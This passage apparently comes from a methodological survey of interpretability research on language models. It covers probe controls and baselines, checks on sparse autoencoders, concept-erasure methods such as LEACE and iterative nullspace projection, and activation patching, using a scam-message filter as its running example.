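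Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of the language model ELMo were not selective. When predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, did not make the neural networks more selective, though other restrictions did. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second layer but substantially less selective. This fits the conditional probing result that about half of the first contextual layer's lead came from information about the word itself.

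Low selectivity can result from the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads a property out of a language model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, which would make it the least selective method in the paper. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain any information about random labels. Each word always gets the same random tag, so a representation that preserves the identity of words contains everything needed to learn the tags. Subtracting the score on random tags therefore lowers the result when the representation preserves word identity, as well as when the probe memorises words.

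*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the preference for simple probes. It recommends the best-performing probe, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter estimate of how much information a representation contains. Both views are reasonable for different claims. Researchers should try the strongest probe available before claiming that the old dimensions lack a distinction. If they claim that a single direction carries it, they should use a linear probe and report its selectivity.

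### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, started from the observation that probe accuracy does not substantially favour pretrained representations over randomly initialised ones. They replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. If Alice has the labels and Bob doesn't, and both use a probe that gives the correct label yᵢ a probability of p(yᵢ | xᵢ), the message takes

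−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits.

This is the loss used earlier for conditional information, summed instead of averaged. But here Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe before the labels, so complicated probes take many bits. In the online code, she sends the labels in blocks. Bob has no probe for the first block of t₁ labels, so each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. They then both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain.

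Suppose Alice sends the categories of 100 urgent messages, half of them scams. Without a probe, this takes 100 bits. With one representation, a probe reaches 90% accuracy after ten messages. The first ten take 10 bits and the other 90 take 0.469 bits each, for a total of 52 bits. With another representation, the probe stays at chance for the first 50 messages and then reaches 90%, for a total of 50 + 50 × 0.469 = 73 bits. An ordinary test after training would give both representations 90%.

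A memorised table has a long description length under the online code, because each new word takes the full log₂ K bits before Bob can learn its tag, or 5 bits per word with 32 tags. Voita and Titov could therefore use a probe with low selectivity at its default settings, without tuning it as Hewitt and Liang's method requires. Voita and Titov also found that description length varied less than accuracy when the settings changed. Description length still can't distinguish fraud from links if both are equally easy to learn.

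### Shuffling labels within a position

A language model's representation of a token (a word or fragment of a word) usually contains some information about the token's position in the text. If the label is more common near the beginning, a probe can score well by using this information.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had this problem. They copied internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled each state by whether the model then answered correctly. States from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones. A linear probe predicted these labels with a mean AUROC of 0.836 on Llama 3.1 8B, and two controls measured how much of that could come from position:

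- The origin control gives all the states at one position the same random label. To predict it, a probe has to work out the position. The AUROC was 0.615.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so each position keeps its real success rate. The AUROC was 0.552.

The origin control gives the higher score because it makes position fully informative, whereas the real success rates vary only moderately along the text. The within-position result is therefore the better estimate of how much position helped, which is about 0.05 of the probe's 0.34 advantage over chance. Averages can hide failures here too. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe for one of the 25 tasks, judging causes, had an AUROC of 0.524 and beat the within-position control by only 0.042.

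*Refit the Probe* (2026) probes models that track a changing state while reading a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control moves each sequence's whole list of labels to another sequence, which keeps label frequencies at each position the same. On the odd-or-even task, control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. This kind of control is good at exposing position effects and leaks, but it does not replace Hewitt and Liang's because it gives the probe no recurring unit to memorise.

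### The best classifier that sees only the text

A classifier that uses only the text, such as the word-count classifier above, is the right baseline for testing whether the model computes something beyond the words.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five language models for properties of short stories about blame, such as whether a character acted intentionally, and compared the probes with three baselines. In all five models, the probes beat those trained on shuffled labels, which stayed near chance. They also generally beat probes given only 64 random projections of the activations. But they beat a classifier based on weighted word counts across most layers only in the three larger models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters. The two smaller models would also have passed if shuffled labels had been the only control.

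Braun uses a broader text baseline when testing whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. A probe tries to separate the suspect questions from questions the model probably hasn't seen. The baseline classifier uses short sequences of characters, simple measures such as length and the share of digits, and the average of the model's word embeddings before any layer has processed them. It also uses statistics on how well an independent language model predicts the text. These statistics make the baseline harder to beat, because they include much of what other detectors of training data rely on.

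A larger baseline can be a weaker one, however. In simulations where the model had memorised nothing, Braun varied the number of inputs to the baseline classifier and tested whether the best layer's probe beat it:

| Inputs to the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96, as many as the probe | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

With more inputs and the same number of examples, the classifier estimates its weights less accurately. The probe then seems to add something, although only the baseline has changed. A researcher with a few hundred urgent messages should therefore tune text classifiers of several sizes on validation data and compare the probe with the best of them.

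Braun took a different route and compared layers with one another. If the weights w on the layers sum to zero, a baseline b that is the same for every layer cancels:

Σ w(accuracy − b) = Σ w × accuracy.

This measures how separability changes with depth instead of how large it is. It fails if surface differences become easier to read in later layers, which led to 72% false positives in one simulation. Braun corrected for this with a placebo comparison between two groups of questions with different surface properties. The model hasn't seen either group, so memory can't explain any difference between them. Subtracting their pattern across layers reduced the false positives to 5%.

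The placebo worked less well on real models because its result depended heavily on how the questions were split. In four audits, its standard deviation across splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the test statistic under shuffled labels. The placebo removes one error but adds this variation, so the test has to account for it. Doing so raised the paper's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

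### Noise dimensions and random directions

Adding a dimension gives the probe one more weight to adjust, which never worsens the fit to the training data and usually improves it, even if the dimension is pure noise. In ordinary linear regression, p noise variables explain on average p/(n − 1) of the variance in n training examples, so twenty noise dimensions would explain about 20% of the variance among 100 urgent messages. On held-out data this gain disappears, and predictions usually get slightly worse because some weights were fitted to noise.

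Conditional probing compares the new dimension with zeros, which give the probe nothing extra to fit. Noise of the same size is an easier baseline to beat on held-out data, and using both baselines can explain a disappointing result. If 20 new features beat noise but not zeros, they probably contain some information, but too little to offset the error added by estimating 20 more weights from so few messages, so more training data might help. Shuffling the new dimension's values between messages is a convenient way to make realistic noise because it preserves their distribution.

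A random direction in the activations is a harder baseline to beat than noise, because its value depends on the message and may track the category by accident. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given target, and the best of 73,728 random directions reaches about 0.1. If two categories lie ten standard deviations apart along the target, and the spread is the same in all directions, they lie one standard deviation apart along that best random direction. It can then sort 69% of examples correctly, even though no feature was learned for the category. Sparse autoencoders have dictionaries of about this size, so a feature that scores 69% might be no better than the best of as many random directions.

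### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature values z, most of them zero, and the decoder uses those values to rebuild the activations:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature has one direction in W_enc, which determines when it is active, and another in W_dec, which it contributes to the reconstruction. The function f sets small or negative values to zero. In the original design, training minimises

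|x − x̂|² + λ Σ|zⱼ|,

where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many features at once. Later designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k largest values for each input, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of inputs together. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

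Researchers hope that a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations accurately from few features will find the same features the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each example. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

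When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. These three could still explain as much variance as TopK because frequent features account for most of it.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3. TopK's result shows that the problem was solvable, which rules out one possible explanation for the other methods' poor results. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict limit TopK applies to every input. They found no such advantage on a real language model, where partly random versions of TopK were competitive with the trained one.

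### Partly random dictionaries

On real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with three versions in which they restricted what training could change:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts the rest.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random start is at least 0.8.
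- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that determine when features are active stay random. Training adjusts their thresholds and the decoder.

They ran the comparison on the model Gemma-2-2B with three kinds of test. In the interpretability test, one language model described a feature from passages that activated it, and a second used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Sparse probing selected the feature that best identified a concept, such as positive reviews, and measured its accuracy. Causal editing swapped feature values between entities such as Paris and Tokyo, and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave its language as French.

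The best partly random version for each test scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing. The trained autoencoder scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. Choosing the best baseline separately for each test hides some differences. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
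| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every test. The frozen decoder comes close on one-feature probing but does much worse at causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across several models, layers and designs, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. These results support the claim that training improves SAE features.

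The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in this space average about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder may have learned a good deal about the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to such a concept to 0.31. Most of the performance remained, with causal editing falling from 0.728 to 0.681 and one-feature probing from 0.659 to 0.637.

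Another defence is that features represent concepts in groups, so a single feature need not represent fraud. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers usually label features and intervene on them one at a time, and that trained autoencoders led the best baseline by only 3–8% even when the probe used five features. They conclude that the usual scores are insufficient evidence that SAEs succeed, not that SAEs fail. For a researcher who has found a "fraud feature" with 70% accuracy, the relevant comparison is the best feature that the same search finds in a partly random dictionary of the same size.

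### Networks with random weights

All three baselines used a fully trained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomised the language model and trained ordinary SAEs on it. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In another control, they kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that even the word's identity was lost.

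A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to recognise where the features were active. Its AUROC was often similar for trained and randomised models, especially the largest ones, and near chance for the control with random embeddings. This is probably because a random network still preserves information about the words through its layers. A feature that responds only to "invoice" is easy to describe and recognise, even if the network has learned nothing about invoices.

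Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. They used entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy stayed low in randomised models but rose from layer to layer in trained ones, as one would expect if later layers combine words into more abstract concepts.

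Untrained networks don't always do so well. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random models in the smallest Pythia models, and cite earlier work in which interpretability scores separated the two in models with one layer. They also cite a chess study in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in a trained model than in a random one. A knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so a network that merely passes on the moves is unlikely to have a feature for it. The comparison is therefore most useful for properties that can nearly be inferred from single words. If a randomised model yields an equally good fraud feature, the trained model may still represent fraud, but the feature's score is no evidence that it does.

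### How much noise the SAE tests contain

A gap of 0.03 between a trained and a partly random SAE means little if repeating the same test can change the score by that much. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this for SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. He ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the scores, two single runs have to differ by about

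2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor √2 appears because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the threshold for a standard deviation estimated from five runs.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing with five features, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.012 |
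| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the same kind of one-feature probing, on the same layer of the same model, and found a gap of 0.029 between the trained BatchTopK SAE and the random baseline. By these thresholds, a single pair of runs couldn't distinguish that gap from zero, so the apparent match between the two partly reflects the test's low sensitivity. With five features the gap was 0.052, well above the threshold of 0.012. These thresholds don't include the further variation from retraining SAEs with new seeds.

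The last two tests in the table have worse problems than noise. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on data in which two properties coincide, such as profession and gender, then removes the features associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most to a probe for one category and checks whether doing so harms that probe more than the others. Chanin ran both tests on SAEs at successive stages of training. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as training proceeded. At its standard setting of 10 features, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of the four SAEs. Taken literally, these scores would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

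Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with how well they recovered those features. Sparse probing with one feature had a rank correlation of +0.70 with true recovery, while targeted probe perturbation had −0.03 at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal had +0.65 when it removed 10 features but −0.64 when it removed 500, and even at 10 it scored a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing with 16 features was near its ceiling, with nearly every SAE exceeding 99% accuracy, although their recovery of the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

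The probing test with 113 datasets did best overall. If the datasets were independent and equally noisy, using 113 instead of 5 would reduce the noise by a factor of √(113/5), or about 4.8. The smallest difference the test could reliably detect fell by a factor of nearly nine, so something else probably helped. Chanin points to choosing the regularisation by cross-validation, which stabilises the probes. Even this test had trouble separating variants of a single design. The 5-dataset version ranked a different one of four variants first for each of three training seeds. Testing one SAE feature on one set of urgent messages involves even less averaging.

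### Choosing controls for a claim

Few claims need every comparison. Someone who only wants a better spam filter doesn't have to show that the model learned about fraud during training. If a text classifier does equally well, they can use that instead, since it takes less compute to run. The same result would refute a researcher's claim that the model understands fraud.

| Claim about the new dimension | Most important comparison |
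| --- | --- |
| It improves on the existing dimensions | zeros and a noise dimension of the same size |
| The representation supplies the answer, not the probe's memory | random labels fixed for each sender or word |
| It reflects content, not place in the text | labels shuffled within each position |
| The model computes something beyond the words | the best classifier that sees only the text |
| Training produced it | the same network with random weights |
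| This SAE feature is special | the best feature from a partly random dictionary |

The baseline has to be searched and tuned as thoroughly as the dimension. If the researcher searched 12 layers and 16,000 features for the best score, the search in the random network or random dictionary has to be equally wide, just as a permutation test repeats the whole search for each shuffle of the labels. Tuning one and leaving the other at its default settings can by itself create a gap between their scores.

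It also helps to score dimension A and the best text classifier on the same messages. Suppose A sorts 90 of the 100 urgent messages correctly and the text classifier sorts 78. Comparing the two percentages as if they came from separate samples wastes information, because both methods get most messages right and differ only on the messages that one of them gets wrong. If A alone is right on 16 messages and the text classifier alone on 4, a fair coin tossed 20 times would give a split at least that uneven about 1.2% of the time, so A very likely adds something to the text. If the split were 3 to 1, a researcher would need a larger sample of urgent messages before claiming anything.

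## Removing or replacing the dimension to see whether the system uses it

A dimension can outperform all these baselines and still have no effect on what the system does. To find out whether the message filter relies on dimension A, a researcher has to change A inside the running filter and see whether its decisions change.

### Readable information that a model does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done about 94% of the time before the removal.

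| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
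| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could read the starts and ends of phrases well, but BERT predicted words just as accurately without this information. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did. We can conclude little from the last row, because BERT's layers have only 768 dimensions and removing any 738 leaves just 30.

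These results apply to one layer and one way of running the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The input in these tests also included the words BERT had to predict. When they hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

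### Why removing one direction is not enough

If w is a direction of length 1, the formula for removing it from a representation h is

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

Projecting out the direction w sets the value along w to zero for every input and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. A probe with weights w then gives every input the same score, but another probe may still detect the property.

*Refit the Probe* uses a two-coordinate representation, h = (y, y), to show why removing a probe's direction may not reveal whether the system needs the information. The representation stores the same yes-or-no answer, y, twice. If the probe reads the first coordinate, its direction is w = (1, 0), and removing w leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the rest of the system reads the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses even though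 the information is still there. If it reads the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though it depends on y.

In the paper, Jiang tested this on small networks of five designs, each with four layers of 128 coordinates. While reading a sequence, each network tracked whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (the parity task), the combined effect of a series of permutations, or how deeply brackets were nested. Jiang trained each design four times on each task, which produced 60 networks. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of them. Yet on the bracket task, removing the direction reduced the accuracy of one design, a transformer, by nearly a third. On the other two tasks, it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which many researchers would have taken as evidence that the networks did not use the information.

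Jiang then kept removing directions and refitting the probe until it fell to chance or reached a limit of 100 directions. In the relative losses below, 0 means that accuracy did not change and 1 means that it fell to chance. The last two rows are for larger pretrained models, with a limit of 256 directions.

| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss | Loss with random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
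| Parity and permutations, nine of ten combinations | 66–100 | 0.78–0.98 | 0–0.039 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Brackets, transformer | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, LSTM | 32 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Mamba and LSTM are designs that update a running memory as they read. The first row shows that directions that had looked irrelevant one at a time accounted for most of the networks' ability to do the task, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

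The Mamba result varied widely between training runs. In one run, 23 removals brought a fresh probe down to 0.514, practically chance, and the network still solved the task. The removals were at the last layer, and everything in the output has to pass through it, so the answer probably survived there in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The bracket results are hard to interpret when many directions are removed, because removing that many at random is also destructive, so the table gives the small networks' bracket losses at 32 directions.

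Many of the removals were also incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations for parity and permutations, some runs reached the limit on removals before the probe's accuracy fell to chance. In the pretrained models, it fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. For the LSTM on parity, a fresh probe still scored 0.859 after 100 removals, yet the network had lost 0.965 of its relative accuracy. As in the two-coordinate example, this loss shows that the network relied on the deleted directions, but not that it needed the information however it was encoded.

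### Choosing what to remove

Iterative nullspace projection fits a probe, removes its direction and repeats. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the procedure because several directions can each capture part of a property. Amnesic probing applies it and then measures how the model's behaviour changes. The drawback is that the procedure deletes a large number of directions, many of which may also serve other purposes.

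Removing one direction can be enough if that direction is the difference between the average representations of the two classes. In the two-coordinate example, the average is (1, 1) when y is 1 and (0, 0) when y is 0, so the difference is the direction (1, 1). Removing it turns every input into (0, 0), which leaves nothing for any probe to read. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tried this on gender in word representations. Removing the difference in means once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

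Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved why this works in *LEACE*. A linear predictor's average output for a category equals its output for the category's average representation. With a convex loss, such as the usual loss of logistic regression, replacing every example with its category's average can't raise the average loss. So if all the categories have the same average, the predictor can't do better than one that ignores its input. The converse also holds, so a property is unreadable in this sense exactly when its categories have equal averages.

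Many transformations equalise the averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representation least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall average, and W is a whitening matrix, which transforms the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened data vary with the category, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula therefore subtracts the part of x that varies with the category. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing the difference in means gives the same result if the data are already centred and whitened, which raw activations rarely are.

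LEACE removes at most one direction when there are two categories. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 directions, while 20 rounds of the iterative method removed 360 and still left the parts of speech partly readable. The choice of method also changed the conclusion, since word prediction dropped most at layer 11 with LEACE but at layer 6 with the iterative method. Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech at the input to every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between coordinates, while random removal left it at 0.69. They attribute much of the difference between LEACE and the older method to damage to other properties.

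A researcher who erases the dimension at several layers has to fit the erasers in order, each on activations that the earlier erasers have changed. An eraser fitted to the original activations may fail because erasing at earlier layers changes what later layers compute.

LEACE's guarantee covers averages over all the data, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it need not hold within each group. Suppose a coordinate averages 0 for both calm and urgent legitimate messages, 6 for the 50 urgent scams, and −5 for the 60 calm scams. The average over all scams is (50 × 6 − 60 × 5) / 110 = 0, so LEACE finds nothing to erase, but the coordinate still separates urgent scams from urgent legitimate messages. To test whether the filter uses a dimension on the confounded group, the researcher has to fit the eraser and run the refit check on that group.

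Equal averages also don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If every legitimate message scores 0, while 90% of scams score 1 and the rest score −9, both categories average 0 but the AUROC is 0.9. A nonlinear reader, such as the later layers of a language model, may recover the category in other ways. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can prevent every nonlinear reader from recovering a property without damaging the rest of the representation.

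### When removal takes other properties with it

A probe may combine the intended property with another that usually accompanies it, so removing the probe's direction damages both. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the intended property alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose a representation of urgent messages has one coordinate for fraud and one for links, and the filter reads only the link coordinate. In 90 messages the two coordinates agree, with scams at (1, 1) and legitimate messages at (−1, −1). In the other ten they disagree, with scams at (3, −1) and legitimate messages at (−3, 1). The fraud coordinate separates the categories perfectly. But a probe that leaves the widest possible gap between the categories uses the direction (1, 1), because this puts the nearest messages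 √2 from the boundary instead of 1. Removing that direction moves the 90 messages to (0, 0), so the filter can only guess on them. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the filter had been using the fraud coordinate.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in real classifiers. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and contradictions often contain words such as "nobody" and "never". They trained the classifier only on examples in which negation did not vary, so it could not learn to rely on negation. They then removed negation by iterative nullspace projection, using data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to varying degrees. The classifier's performance fell to chance at every correlation they tried except zero, so someone using an amnesic test would have wrongly concluded that it relied on negation.

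LEACE has the same problem. If links are more common in scams, the average of a link coordinate differs between the two categories, and LEACE has to change that coordinate to make the averages equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a later method, SPLINCE, which also equalises the averages but preserves the covariance between the representation and the main task's label. The more direct remedy is to fit the eraser on data with equal numbers of examples for each of the four combinations of fraud and links.

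To check for this kind of damage, Elazar and colleagues attached the property's true label to each stripped representation and retrained BERT's output layer. Word-prediction accuracy rose to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations had destroyed other information as well. Comparing these figures with the original 94% slightly overstates the recovery, because attaching the labels to the intact representation and retraining also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Kumar and colleagues recommend also running the same removal on a classifier that could not have learned the property. If that classifier's accuracy falls too, the removal is deleting something else.

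### A procedure for removal

A removal test on the message filter could go like this:

1. Choose a layer and fit the direction or eraser on urgent messages in which fraud is balanced against links and other known rivals.
2. Remove the direction from the same activations that the probe read.
3. Fit new probes, both linear and nonlinear, to the changed activations, and score them on held-out messages. If they beat chance, remove more directions.
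4. Measure the filter's accuracy on urgent messages before and after the removal.
5. Repeat the removal with many random subspaces of the same size.
6. Measure what happens to abilities that should not depend on the dimension.

Suppose that removing A's subspace lowers accuracy on urgent messages from 90% to 52% but leaves accuracy on calm messages at 93%, and that removing random subspaces lowers accuracy on urgent messages only to 89%. This would be strong evidence that the filter uses A, because removing A would reduce accuracy only on the messages for which A has a reading. If accuracy on calm messages also fell, to 70%, the removal would have done more general damage.

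The second step is easy to get wrong without noticing. In the Mamba implementation that Jiang used, each block returns two sets of numbers whose sum is the layer's full output. Storing only one of them gives the state from one block earlier, which differed from the correct state by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at the ends. For Pythia, the standard software returns the last layer's output only after an additional normalisation. A simple check is to write the stored activations back unchanged and confirm that the model's output stays the same.

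Differences in scale between coordinates can also make a removal test misleading. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, then convert the probe's weights back. The conversion gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary, so the representation may vary very little along the resulting direction, leaving almost nothing to remove. In a pretrained Mamba model on the parity task, the representation varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing that direction lowered relative accuracy by 0.02%, while removing a whole subspace lowered it by 89%. Random directions with about the same variance as the probe's are therefore a useful additional control.

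Testing several layers is also useful, because the layer where a probe works best may not be the one where removing its direction has the largest effect. In the same Mamba model fine-tuned for brackets, the probe worked best at the last layer, where removing its direction reduced accuracy by 0.7% in relative terms. Four layers earlier, the reduction was 46%.

### Swapping a dimension between two inputs

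Removal can push activations to values that no real input produces, and a system may fail on those for reasons unrelated to the category. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, avoids some of this by replacing the dimension's value with its value for another input. If h represents the input under test, s represents the source and v is a direction of length 1, the new representation is

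h′ = h + (v · s − v · h)v.

For the message filter, a researcher could take an urgent scam and an urgent legitimate message that match in length, links and source. Giving the legitimate message the scam's value of A should make the filter classify it as a scam, and the opposite swap should make the scam pass. Swapping the values between two scams should not change how either is classified. According to Barez and colleagues, removal tests what happens when the information is lost, while patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

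Removing a single direction and replacing the entire state can give very different results. In the pretrained Mamba model on the parity task, Jiang replaced the entire state at the second-to-last layer for one position in the sequence. This restored 97.5% of the difference in the model's preference for the correct answer, even though removing any single direction there didn't seem to matter. Replacing the entire state shows that the layer contains the answer, but not which dimension does.

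Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned swapping into a test of whether a feature controls one property and leaves others alone. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. To test a feature for continents, the researcher runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copies the feature's value into a prompt about Paris, and reads the answer. Two scores measure the result:

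- **Cause** is how often the intended attribute changes to the source's value, so that the model places Paris in Asia.
- **Iso** (for isolation) is how often the other attributes keep their original values, so that people in Paris still speak French.

The final score is the average of the two. The features come from training data, and the test uses either new entities or new prompts. Huang and colleagues also keep only facts that the model gets right without intervention, so a wrong answer after a swap can't be an error the model would have made anyway.

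On Llama 2 7B, swapping the whole representation scored 40.5% for new entities. This swap tends to change every attribute together, and a method that always changed everything would score 50% at best. Sparse autoencoder features scored 48.6% and directions from a linear probe scored 48.8%. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace directly on swaps to produce the desired answers, scored 56.5%. Also training it to leave the other attributes unchanged raised its score to 60.1% for new entities, and from 57.3% to 65.6% for new prompts. Enlarging a feature generally raised Cause (how often the target attribute changed as intended) and lowered Iso (how often the other attributes stayed the same), so a researcher who reports only Cause can get a better result by swapping more of the representation.

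Every supervised method failed to separate certain pairs of attributes, including country and language, and latitude and longitude. The model may store them together, or it may infer one from the other, since people in a city that moved to Japan would plausibly speak Japanese. A researcher listing what a swap should leave unchanged therefore has to exclude the consequences of the category. For example, if the filter sends scams to a separate folder, the folder should change along with the verdict.

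### Can a swap create the effect it measures?

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a successful swap can be misleading. They describe a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third. The output therefore equals x and comes from the third value. The first value varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

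Now suppose a researcher swaps along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two hidden values. With x = 1 and a source of 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces exactly the source's output without changing the third value, which normally carries the signal. It does this by using the difference between the inputs in the first value to change the second, which the network never uses in ordinary operation.

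The same thing seemed to happen in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in one of the model's MLP layers. These layers process each position separately, and earlier work had found them unimportant for this task. They found another direction in the residual stream, the running sum to which all the layers add their output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the other name on average.

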